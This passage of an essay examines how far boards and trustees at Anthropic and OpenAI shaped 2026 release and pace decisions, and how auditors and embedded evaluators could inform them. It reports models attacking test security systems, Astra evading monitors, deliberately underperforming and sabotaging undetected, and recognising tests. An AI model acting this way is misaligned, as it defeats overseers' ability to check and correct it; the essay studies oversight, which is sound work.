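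However, "encouraged" could mean that the trustees talked reluctant executives into the restriction, or that they praised a plan the executives already favoured, in which case the outcome would have been the same without them. One anonymous source is not enough to establish which happened.

The trustees' "encouragement" would carry much more weight with executives if the trustees could also have stopped the release. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a Wall Street Journal article, reports that the trust can block important company decisions, under terms that Anthropic has not disclosed. That is a stronger power than the advance notice of certain key actions that the trust's designers described in 2023. The Journal may have been referring to a newer or unpublished power, or to the trustees' ability to replace directors.

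The trust's membership has also changed since April. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, lists four trustees in October: Neil Buddy Shah, who runs a health charity and chairs the trust; Richard Fontaine, who heads a national-security think tank; Ben Bernanke; and Stubbs. Bernanke joined in July and Stubbs in October, both after the rollout began. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar left in August to become Anthropic's chief global affairs officer. A trustee who might one day work for the executives has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if he owns no shares, though nothing suggests that the prospect of a job affected Cuéllar's advice.

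Anthropic also faced pressure to widen access. According to Suzuki Shoten, Reuters reported on April 16 that the US government was preparing to make a version of Mythos available to major federal agencies. A board that approves a limited release therefore needs to know who else is likely to ask for the model and how the company will respond.

### Four weeks between Astra's rating and its release

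OpenAI's decisions about Astra are much better documented, at least on the technical side. After the Hugging Face break-in, the company had already paused some of its most advanced training, including some of Astra's, for two weeks. On the evening of August 6 it concluded that it could not rule out a "critical" rating for Astra's hacking skills, according to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026). It announced this the next day, after first telling a reporter, as Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) describes.

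Under OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, a model is critical for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended real systems and turn them into working attacks without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. No earlier OpenAI model had received the rating.

The evidence that Astra could exploit serious software flaws was strong. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on September 1, 2026, describes giving the model 20 recently disclosed serious flaws in V8, the software that runs web pages' code in the Chrome browser. Astra turned them into working attacks much more often than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and also found two unknown flaws. In a separate assessment led by experts, it broke out of a hardened browser's protections and ran commands on the computer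 running the browser.

OpenAI released Astra on September 3, four weeks after the first warning. In those weeks it paused internal work that didn't meet new security requirements, and extended automated monitoring to all of Astra's work as an agent, including training and tests. The tests that led to the break-in had lacked such monitoring. OpenAI made Astra available to everyone, but at first limited its most advanced hacking skills to a small group of testers, with other defenders to follow. Anthropic had similarly chosen an option between a full release and none for Mythos.

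The Safety and Security Committee (SSC) had the formal power to stop the release, and company leaders were supposed to brief it on safety tests for major models, as Peters reported in The Verge in 2024. The committee's members at that time included Paul Nakasone, a former head of the National Security Agency. If he was still a member in 2026, the SSC had at least one person well qualified to question a cybersecurity rating.

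None of OpenAI's three announcements about Astra between August 7 and September 3 mentions the committee or the board. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that Amelia Glaese, a vice president of research, explained the rating to reporters. These facts are weak evidence that directors were not involved, because companies rarely describe internal approvals when they launch a product. Earlier in the year, the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, testified that two formal requests for delay had been made, but their details remain unpublished. The committee could have questioned Glaese's team for a month or agreed after a briefing on September 2.

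### What the directors would have had to weigh

If the committee examined Astra before its release, it would have seen encouraging results. In one trial, OpenAI gave models very hard hacking tasks in which attacking the surrounding security systems offered a possible shortcut. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked those systems in 56% of attempts, and Astra never did. In another trial, Astra refused 91.5% of requests that used tricks to obtain forbidden hacking help, compared with 59% for Sol.

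The change log of OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) records that on September 9, six days after the release, the company clarified how the shortcut test related to Astra's training and to the break-in. OpenAI also added that a lack of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings, and that readers should consider the results together with signs that the model could tell when someone was testing it. Directors may have heard these caveats before the release. If they saw only what the public saw, they had a score of zero without the reasons to doubt it that they should have had.

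Another finding, that Astra was harder to monitor than Sol, raised a question of strategy. Astra was better at controlling the written reasoning that OpenAI's monitors read. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when researchers told Astra to evade the monitors, it could deliberately do badly on a test without being caught and sometimes completed acts of sabotage undetected. OpenAI stresses that these results came mostly from experiments in which it had instructed the model to hide, and that Astra broke security rules less often than Sol overall.

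Releasing Astra therefore meant accepting a model that behaved better but was harder to check. Whether that was a good trade depends on how far the developer trusts its evidence of good behaviour and whether the next model is likely to be even harder to read. A pass mark can't settle this, so a director would want to know what keeping Astra readable would have required and how many months it would have taken.

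On August 28, six days before releasing Astra, OpenAI also restarted a large training run for future versions of it, which it had held back longer than the rest. Users never saw this decision, but its stakes may have been higher than those of the release, since the run would produce a still more capable model. OpenAI says it restarted the run after putting new safety and security requirements in place. Management could therefore hardly claim that the restart was an ordinary business matter outside the SSC's right to approve safety and security actions. It is not known whether management asked for that approval.

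OpenAI also permanently switched off an unreleased model that had played a key part in the break-in, according to Fortune (2026). The board is not known to have had a role in that decision either.

### The withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra

Before the end of September, OpenAI had scrapped the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns, according to *OpenAI Pulls New AI Model Over Safety Concerns, but There's a Catch* (Smith, 2026). The article appeared on RedState, a conservative political site and a poor source for how OpenAI reached a decision. Abandoning a model costs a developer far more than delaying it for a few weeks. Outsiders don't know whether the SSC or executives made the decision. An order from the SSC would be the strongest known use of its powers, while a decision by executives would show that they were willing to take a loss for safety but would not be evidence about the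 committee.

Altman had at least prepared the public for such a decision. In an interview published two weeks earlier, Fortune's *Sam Altman on the burden of leading OpenAI amid AI safety concerns* (2026), he said that OpenAI should not train or deploy a model without a credible case that people could control and monitor it, and that it would do what they intended. He also argued that safety should come before business demands in deciding how fast the company moved. In Crawford and Sobel's model, a call for caution is the kind of message directors can believe. But Altman was speaking to the public after a damaging security failure, when sounding cautious had obvious benefits.

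An unreleased OpenAI system had just solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the mathematics of fluids, and Altman also said in the interview that he had not expected this so soon. He had better information about OpenAI's models than any outside director, so a board that relies on its chief executive's forecasts may be surprised too.

### "Only if the others do"

Besides deciding on individual releases, the companies had to say publicly in 2026 where they stood on the overall pace of AI development, in response to a petition called *Pacing the Frontier*. Anthropic gave its position in the S-1 it filed in October. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic will let outside evaluators work inside the company, but will adopt the other measures only if the whole industry does. Altman took a similar position in his Fortune interview, calling for common standards among AI developers and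 for cooperation between the United States and China on safety rules.

A company that slows down alone may lose the lead to a less careful rival, along with money and influence, while the technology advances almost as fast as before. This is the argument for waiting until other companies slow down too. The argument against waiting is that if every company does it, none will slow down.

Which argument is better depends on what each company would do if it believed the others would slow down. Suppose there are two developers, and one of them values slowing down together at 10, racing each other at 4, and slowing down alone at 0, in invented units. If it values racing ahead while the rival slows at 7, it should slow down whenever it thinks the rival is more than 57% likely to do the same. Promises, inspections and shared standards could then raise confidence enough for both to slow. If it values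 racing ahead alone at 12, it should race whatever the rival does, and any offer to slow down "only if the others do" would mean very little.

A board could find out which case applies to its company by asking the chief executive what she would do if the main rival paused tomorrow, and whether the company has planned for that. No public record shows that any board has asked these questions.

Anthropic's answer probably lies partly in its business plan. According to Mowshowitz, the plan in the S-1 centers on "closing the loop", or using AI to do the research that produces better AI, and Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. Few strategic choices could matter more, because success might make the pace of development much harder for people to control. Mowshowitz also thinks the company plays down both the danger and its own willingness to make real sacrifices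 for safety. Some of this may be because companies use an S-1 to list every threat to their business, including falling behind, so that investors can't later complain that nobody warned them.

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's cash at $131 billion, which would cover a delay of several months. But its computing commitments are about six times as large, and it can pay for them only if revenue keeps growing. The directors who approved those contracts made a later slowdown more expensive, whether or not they discussed one.

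### What Anthropic's board had to approve

The S-1 is better evidence of a board's involvement than an interview or a blog post. Under the Securities Act of 1933, a majority of a company's directors must sign it, and investors can sue directors over serious misstatements unless they made a reasonable investigation. The directors in early October were Dario and Daniela Amodei, Yasmin Razavi, Reed Hastings, Chris Liddell and Vas Narasimhan, according to loops. Directors face almost no liability under Delaware law for a bad strategy, but securities law gives them a personal reason to read a description of that strategy carefully. However, they would have read it mainly for accuracy, and a director can confirm that the company plans to automate AI research without having considered whether it should.

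Under the company's rules, the board must also have approved the February change to Anthropic's safety policy that removed the promise to pause alone. Within nine months, then, the directors had formally accepted in both a safety policy and a document for investors that Anthropic will not stop alone, so the position is hard to describe as the executives' private view. But neither document shows whether the directors compared it with an alternative, such as a promise to pause for a fixed period and see whether rivals followed, or what advice the trustees gave.

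The trustees now have a regular occasion to comment in public, because Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), which the company intends to publish every year, ends with a commentary from the trust. In the report, the company judges itself against five goals, including solving the technical problems of AI safety and making safety a universal practice that the law supports. None of the goals sets a pace of development, so the format doesn't require the company or the trustees to defend one.

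### OpenAI's limit on superintelligence

On November 30 OpenAI went beyond calling for shared standards. *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman, OpenAI president Greg Brockman and the company, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human abilities, becomes relative to people. They still consider it imperative to build smarter AI for now.

If taken seriously, the statement sets an upper limit on the company's ambitions, like the limits that work well in the economic theory of delegation, and executives could act as they chose until they reached it. But the limit restrains them only if someone else decides where it lies and when the company has reached it. Altman and Brockman signed the statement without the Foundation's board, and it is not clear that the Foundation has a vote on the limit. The Foundation must approve a change to OpenAI's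 mission, but executives could present a limit on capability as a way of carrying out the existing mission.

The idea had been public for weeks. Webindia123's *Human control must set limits on superintelligence, says OpenAI's Sam Altman* (2026) reported on November 4 that Altman wanted human control to remain a fundamental condition of AI development. OpenAI had also written in *Our principles* that it expected periods when it would have to solve serious safety problems with governments and other developers before going further. The directors may have discussed the limit long before November, or they may have heard about it at roughly the same time as everyone else. A board cannot change a position that its chief executive has announced in interviews without embarrassing him.

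Altman and Brockman don't entirely agree either. In an interview with the New York Times on November 18, Altman said they both thought handing control to AI would be a terrible idea but differed over the risks and the safeguards, according to EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026). Their disagreement is useful to a board because each can point out the other's weak arguments, and directors learn little about a proposal's flaws when they hear only a single agreed version.

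### What is known of each decision

| Decision in 2026 | Who announced it | Known role of board or trustees | Quality of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone (February) | Anthropic | Policy requires board approval and consultation with the LTBT | Good for the approval rule, none for any discussion |
| Restricted release of Mythos (April) | Anthropic | Trustees encouraged it | One unnamed source in the Financial Times |
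| Two-week training pause at OpenAI (after the July break-in) | OpenAI | None known | First-hand company account of the pause itself |
| Restart of the large training run (August 28) | OpenAI | None known, though the SSC's approval right probably applied | First-hand company account of the restart itself |
| Release of Astra (September 3) | OpenAI | The SSC could have halted it; no record of what it did | Good for the committee's power, none for its use |
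| Withdrawal of GPT-6.1 Astra (September) | OpenAI | None known | One partisan outlet |
| Plan to automate research and not slow down alone (October) | Anthropic, in its S-1 | A majority of directors must sign | A legal filing, through Mowshowitz's reading |
| Limits on superintelligence (November 30) | Altman, Brockman and OpenAI | None known | First-hand statement, without a board signature |

After OpenAI dismissed him, Mikita Balesni said he had talked with board members about commitments to keep models monitorable. That question had become urgent because Astra was less monitorable. His remark is the closest thing to a record of directors debating any of these decisions.

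### The case that boards shape these choices

A defender of these boards would argue first that a powerful overseer seldom needs to act. If executives know that the SSC can halt a release, they will bring it a proposal that it is likely to accept. When Astra was ready for release, its most dangerous skills had been restricted and its monitoring extended, which is roughly what a demanding committee would have asked for. On this view, the committee would have influenced the launch without refusing anything, so it would be unsurprising that the announcements don't mention it.

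Directors can also shape strategy in advance by approving limits. OpenAI first published its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, long before any model came near the critical level. When Astra came near that level, the company slowed down within a day, despite competition from other developers and without needing an emergency board vote. At Anthropic, three of the six directors sitting in early October had been chosen by trustees with no financial stake in the company. Such directors may share the trustees' outlook closely enough that neither group needs to overrule the other.

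Between April and September the two companies restricted one model, paused training, delayed a second model and abandoned a third. Each decision lost the company money or time. Economic theory assumes that executives want to go faster than their boards do, so these cautious decisions offer some support for the view that the boards were holding them back. But the executives may have been cautious themselves, because the July break-in had frightened them or because they were worried about regulators and lawsuits. The Mythos decision, however, came before the break-in, and it is the only one for which someone has described the trustees' role.

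### The case that they ratify them

A sceptic would reply that the companies changed their limits when the limits started to matter. As competition intensified, Anthropic removed its promise to pause unilaterally. OpenAI was rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August, while Astra was reaching the framework's highest level. The 2025 version promises to stop further development at the critical level in certain fields. In practice, the company paused the work that failed its new security requirements, continued on a smaller scale, and restarted the large run three weeks after the warning. Its new safeguards may well justify that. But a limit gives the board little control if management decides what it means only as the company reaches it, unless the directors also work out what it means.

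The cautious decisions also affected how the companies released particular models, for days or weeks. None is known to have changed either company's direction. Anthropic still planned to automate its own research, and OpenAI was training Astra's successors before Astra was available to the public. If directors had real influence over strategy, one would expect to see it in decisions about training runs and computing contracts, where each company commits itself earliest. Those are the decisions with the least evidence of a board's role.

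Inside OpenAI, the people visibly setting the direction are executives. The Information's *Brockman Pushes OpenAI Toward Cybersecurity—and a Showdown Over AI Safety* reports that Brockman called the chief revenue officer, Denise Dresser, in August to tell her that her time there was ending, eight months after she had started. His push to make cybersecurity a larger part of the business is a strategic bet that gives the company a commercial reason to want models with the same skills that led to Astra's critical rating. The SSC can judge whether each such model is safe enough to release, but it is up to the company's board to decide whether OpenAI should build a business on them, and its directors may weigh investors' returns in that decision.

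The sceptics have the stronger argument about pace. The two sides are closer on releases, because the SSC has real power to refuse them and has delayed models before, and because the trustees may have helped to keep Mythos out of general use. A single dated record could change this assessment, such as a paper from the SSC setting conditions for Astra in August, or minutes in which Anthropic's directors asked what would happen if the company chose not to close the loop.

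## Ways to give boards information that management does not control

Directors at Anthropic and OpenAI learn about the pace of development mainly from the executives who set it. They could also learn about it from internal auditors, outside evaluators who work inside the company, a director with specialist knowledge, or written records of who decided what. Both companies have begun to let in outside evaluators, and OpenAI's nonprofit has appointed a specialist. Internal audit of AI safety and public decision records are still mostly proposals.

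### Internal auditors

An internal auditor checks whether a company's controls work and reports to the board rather than to the managers in charge of those controls. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) describes how this could work at a frontier AI developer. A chief audit executive proposes what to examine in the coming months, and the board approves the plan. The profession's global standards also give the board a say in appointing and removing the chief audit executive, so a chief executive who disliked a finding could not dismiss that person without the board. The auditors can be employees, an outside firm, or a small internal team that hires specialists. Using employees puts the company's secrets at less risk, but an outside firm is more credible when it clears management.

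The auditors could examine a model directly, checking whether tests for dangerous abilities reflect its real behaviour and whether its filters block harmful answers. They could also examine the systems around the model, such as access controls, monitoring and incident response. A third option is to examine the company's governance, including how warnings reach senior people and how executives override a safeguard. Gomez and colleagues find that model audits give the most direct evidence of danger. But they need scarce specialists, can delay a release, and go out of date quickly as attackers find new methods. Governance audits are the cheapest, and their findings last longest.

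The Hugging Face break-in suggests what the cheaper audits might find. OpenAI's monitoring software did not cover its hacking tests. An auditor could have discovered this without understanding the models, by comparing a list of tests with a list of what the software monitored. A governance audit might have found the e-mails in which employees asked for better monitoring and executives put the release schedule first. The directors would then have learned about a strategic choice from an audit that only checked whether the company handled warnings properly.

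Auditors measure a company against its own rules and plans, so if no rule limits how fast it may train larger models, they probably have little to tell directors about speed. Gomez and colleagues put major model releases roughly 110 days apart, so a yearly audit could be three releases out of date. Quarterly or continuous audits would be more current but would take up more of the development and safety teams' time.

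No AI developer's experience yet supports this design. BP had process safety audits before the Texas City explosion, but its leaders either did not get them or did not act on them. Gomez and colleagues also cite a warning from Jonas Schuett, an early advocate of internal audit for AI, that auditors may struggle to stay independent in fast-moving companies led by their founders. The description fits Anthropic well. The law may push some developers towards internal audit anyway. Those that sign the EU's Code of Practice must make someone, who could be an internal auditor, responsible for assessing how well they manage large-scale risks, and must report the results to the board or an equivalent body.

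### Outside evaluators inside the company

Until recently, outside researchers often tested a model only shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) points out that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose much earlier in development, so tests of a finished model could not have caught it. Many risks also depend on the company's procedures, such as whether its monitors cover every use of a model, and outsiders can't judge these procedures from the product.

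On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR, the nonprofit that had helped investigate the break-in, had started work with "employee-like access". *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six members and that Anthropic can't veto their findings. A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit research lab Transluce, and Goodfire, a company that studies models' internal workings.

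| | METR at Anthropic | Assessors at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Employee-like | Narrower, and different for each project. Transluce gets a handful of models and selected tests for six weeks. Apollo has six people there for four months. METR studies OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward). |
| Redaction | Anthropic can require narrow cuts. METR may disclose them and say whether its findings depended on what is missing. | OpenAI can request cuts to confidential information. Apollo and Transluce may explain how the cuts affected their conclusions. |
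| Publication | METR publishes without a company veto. | The assessors publish, but Transluce may not report results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. |
| Route to the board | Unclear, apart from the public reports | Transluce gives its unredacted findings to the SSC. |

METR's team at Anthropic has better access than Transluce's team at OpenAI. Sam Altman promised the same access as METR's in September, and three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed asked the company to keep that promise. But Transluce says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides whether to grant each request for more access. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's pledge.

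Employees' accounts are the hardest information for the assessors to use. The terms Mowshowitz quotes allow Apollo to publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if an employee whom OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before they talk in any depth. An employee whose warning the executives had already rejected therefore could not discuss it with Apollo in depth without the company knowing. Assessors also cannot read internal Slack messages, according to Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale. OpenAI told NPR that no standards yet exist for such work, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.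 On December 4, EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported that the limits might prevent Apollo from reaching a definite finding.

OpenAI's programme has a clear advantage for directors, because the SSC will receive findings from Transluce that the public won't see, including any about internal models. The committee badly needs findings about internal models, since the model mainly responsible for the July break-in was one that OpenAI never intended to release. If Transluce disputes access or redactions, it must first go to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate the dispute to executives and the SSC, and if that isn't enough, it can raise its concerns with the committee directly. It is less clear what the other assessors will send the committee. Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks its role looks a lot like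 contract work.

The four projects mostly concern how models behave and whether OpenAI would notice bad behaviour. Reliable answers would improve the SSC's reports on models and incidents. They would not help the committee decide whether OpenAI should be in a race, though a worrying enough answer would be a reason to delay the next training run.

METR's presence at both Anthropic and OpenAI could help with a more strategic question, whether each company can trust the other to slow down. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called embedded evaluators the key step in making promises about pace verifiable. METR could not tell Anthropic's directors what it had learned inside OpenAI, but it could in principle tell both boards that both companies were keeping an agreement.

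Cotra (2026), who worked on METR's report about the break-in, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that talk of verification is premature because companies' claims about losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify or disprove. She wants outsiders to investigate the major questions themselves and publish as much of the evidence as possible, so that readers can judge the evaluators too. Directors would also benefit, because an evaluator's conclusion without the evidence is no easier to check than a chief executive's.

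### What METR saw that the public did not

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August with parts removed, argues that the company's models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, meaning aims that conflict with their developer's. The argument rests on eight claims, including that the models probably lack strong covert abilities, that severe misalignment unknown to the company is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed this argument for METR, using the report's internal version, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*.

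Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but mainly because of the models' limited capabilities. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the published evidence suggested.

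A board that received only the ratings would have seen "low" from both management and the reviewers, and might have moved on to the next item. For strategy, the reasons matter more than the rating. If the risk is low because the safeguards are good, they may also work on the next model. If it is low only because the models are too weak to do great harm, that reason will stop applying as the company carries out its plans to make them stronger. A director who read the full review would therefore have good grounds to ask about the next training run.

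METR's review was fairly light, and METR agreed to it before getting employee-like access. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, so they gave an outside opinion on information that management had selected. Anthropic also had the right to veto the review or cut any part of it, but did neither. METR made only minor changes in response to Anthropic's comments.

METR saw much more when it studied how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. The company's strategy depends on automating that research. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative in reaching them. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.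 METR published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

A companion paper, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), agrees that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. The August report lists an updated threshold for automated AI research among the changes to company policy. Directors would need to know what had changed and whether the models had crossed the threshold.

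Directors have a duty to protect the company's secrets, so concern about helping competitors is a poor reason to keep evidence from them, though it is a fair reason to keep it from the public. It is unclear whether Anthropic's directors or the trustees of its Long-Term Benefit Trust received METR's full findings. If they read only the public version, they saw the conclusions but not most of the best evidence.

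Outside criticism can also change what a company writes. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) found that an earlier report, from February, did not adequately support its conclusion that the risk from automated research was very low. METR (2026) then issued an updated review to cover changes it expected Anthropic to make to the public version.

### A specialist on OpenAI's nonprofit board

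Someone on the board still has to recognise which findings matter. Paul Christiano, who joined the SSC in September, is unusually well placed to do this because he led OpenAI's research on alignment (making models act as people intend) from 2017 to 2021 and founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that works on alignment. He can question a safety report without needing its writers to explain it.

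In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) gives reasons for joining that concern strategy more than incidents. He expects that AI could fully automate AI research within several months to several years. Each improvement might then produce better automated researchers, which would make further improvements, and six months could bring more progress in algorithms than nearly a decade has brought so far. Developers also train AI agents to earn as much reward as they can, which might lead the agents to seek power and hide what they have done.

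Christiano puts the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control at 4% over the next year and 15% over three years, and stresses that these are subjective estimates. He does not think the AI industry, including OpenAI, is on track to make that risk acceptable, and he lists slowing development as one step a company can take alone. He also says his joining is not an endorsement of OpenAI's safety practices. The SSC therefore has a member who already had concerns about the pace of development when he joined and can raise them without an incident report.

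Christiano can vote on only some of the matters that concern him. As an observer on the company's own board, he can hear its plans for products and spending but not vote on them. He is also a senior technical adviser at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the US government body that evaluates frontier models. The OpenAI Foundation disclosed that in that job he will recuse himself from all matters concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations. These recusals do not limit his work on the board.

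Expert directors have a mixed record in research on banks. Minton, Taillard and Williamson (2014), in *Financial Expertise of the Board, Risk Taking, and Performance*, found that American banks whose independent directors had more financial expertise took more risk before the 2007–2008 crisis. They performed slightly better than other banks before the crisis and much worse during it. The experts seem to have supported risks that looked good for shareholders at the time. The pattern was not the result of powerful chief executives choosing experts who would approve anything.

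Ellul and Yerramilli (2013), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, scored American banks on the strength and independence of their risk management. A bank scored higher if its chief risk officer was senior and well paid and if its board's risk committee was experienced and active. Banks with high scores before the financial crisis had a lower risk of extreme losses, fewer bad loans and better results during it. Cautious banks may have been more willing to hire strong risk officers, so the officers may not explain all of the difference.

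The two findings are compatible if expertise makes people better at whatever their job rewards. Expert directors who served shareholders helped their banks take risks that looked profitable, whereas strong risk officers were there to limit risk. Christiano's role is closer to a risk officer's, because he sits on a committee that exists to limit danger and may not weigh shareholders' interests on safety questions. The bank studies give more reason to worry about an AI expert on the company's board who shares the executives' confidence in the technology. But Christiano is a part-time director, so unlike a risk officer he is not at the company every day. A developer's board might gain as much from raising the rank and pay of its head of safety as from recruiting another expert.

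### A public record of who can refuse

*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke et al., 2026) proposes that developers publicly answer three questions. Who inside the company can stop a decision, and who answers for approving it? Who outside checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree? What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it? Each answer should give a person's name, a date, a number that someone else could measure, and a previously used or tested power to stop the work. If nobody has used or tested that power, the company should admit it.

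Under the proposal, a company would also keep a record of each important decision, starting before it acts. The record would show who supplied the evidence, who challenged the decision and what they said, who made the decision, whether the company could still reverse it, and what happened afterwards. An outside supervisor would read the full record, and the public would get a summary. The supervisor would keep the challengers' names confidential so that junior staff could object safely. Until such a supervisor exists, a board committee could read the full record.

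This remedy could help boards judge strategy more directly than internal audit could, because the record would include the earlier choices that make a release almost inevitable. For example, an entry on OpenAI's August 28 restart of its large training run would show who approved it and whether anyone had objected, neither of which is public.

Rosenbacke and colleagues think the most informative figure is the number of decisions that changed after a challenge. It would include cases that a count of refusals misses, such as a committee getting a plan altered before the vote. They also want developers to publish how long they take to build a system and how long they take to check it. If building kept getting faster and checking did not, directors would have a simple warning that the company's oversight was not keeping up with its development.

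The evidence comes mostly from a comparison of fifty older safeguards, including football referees, the cord that lets any Toyota worker stop the production line, and automatic trading halts on stock exchanges. Almost every one began as a single rule that one party adopted without waiting for the others. However, people mostly remember the rules that lasted, so the comparison can't show how many similar rules failed to last.

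The proposal could also fail in practice. Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company might log objections only after the decision, and that a name is "decoration" if the record can't change anything. Company lawyers might also resist, since plaintiffs would look for written warnings that an executive overrode. But under the business judgment rule, a record of the evidence, the objection and the reasons for going ahead would help directors defend a lawful but risky decision that turned out badly.

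### Cost, secrecy, capture and overload

Expense is the weakest objection at companies of this size. Transluce is accepting no payment from OpenAI, which provides only computing, equipment and a temporary workspace. The stronger objections are that such work takes up scarce specialists' time and can delay a release.

Secrecy is a more serious problem, because an auditor with the same access as an employee could leak the same secrets. Gomez and colleagues discuss ways to reduce this risk, such as tiered access, time limits and secure "clean rooms". Each of these gives whoever administers it some control over what the auditor sees, so a board should know who that is.

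Gyges argues that METR can't meaningfully check Anthropic because it is too small, too close to the company, and has no authority that Anthropic could not revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Anthropic says its evaluators should hold no equity in the company they evaluate. That rule addresses financial interests, but not friendship or the wish to be invited back. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion before Goodfire turned it down, according to Mowshowitz.

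METR's published criticism of Anthropic's risk reports is good evidence that Anthropic has not captured the evaluator so far. But METR's access is less secure than that of a bank supervisor, whose powers come from law. A board could make evaluators' access more secure by hiring them itself and requiring management to get the board's consent before ending that access.

Every remedy also gives directors more to read, and many already spend too much time on monitoring. If the SSC also receives audit findings, evaluators' reports and decision records, it may have even less time to consider the company's direction. Directors could ask for a one-page list of only the points on which outsiders disagree with management and the decisions that depend on those points. For Anthropic's August report, the list would have had at least two entries: how much its safeguards contributed to the low risk, and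 whether its models had already crossed the early-warning threshold.
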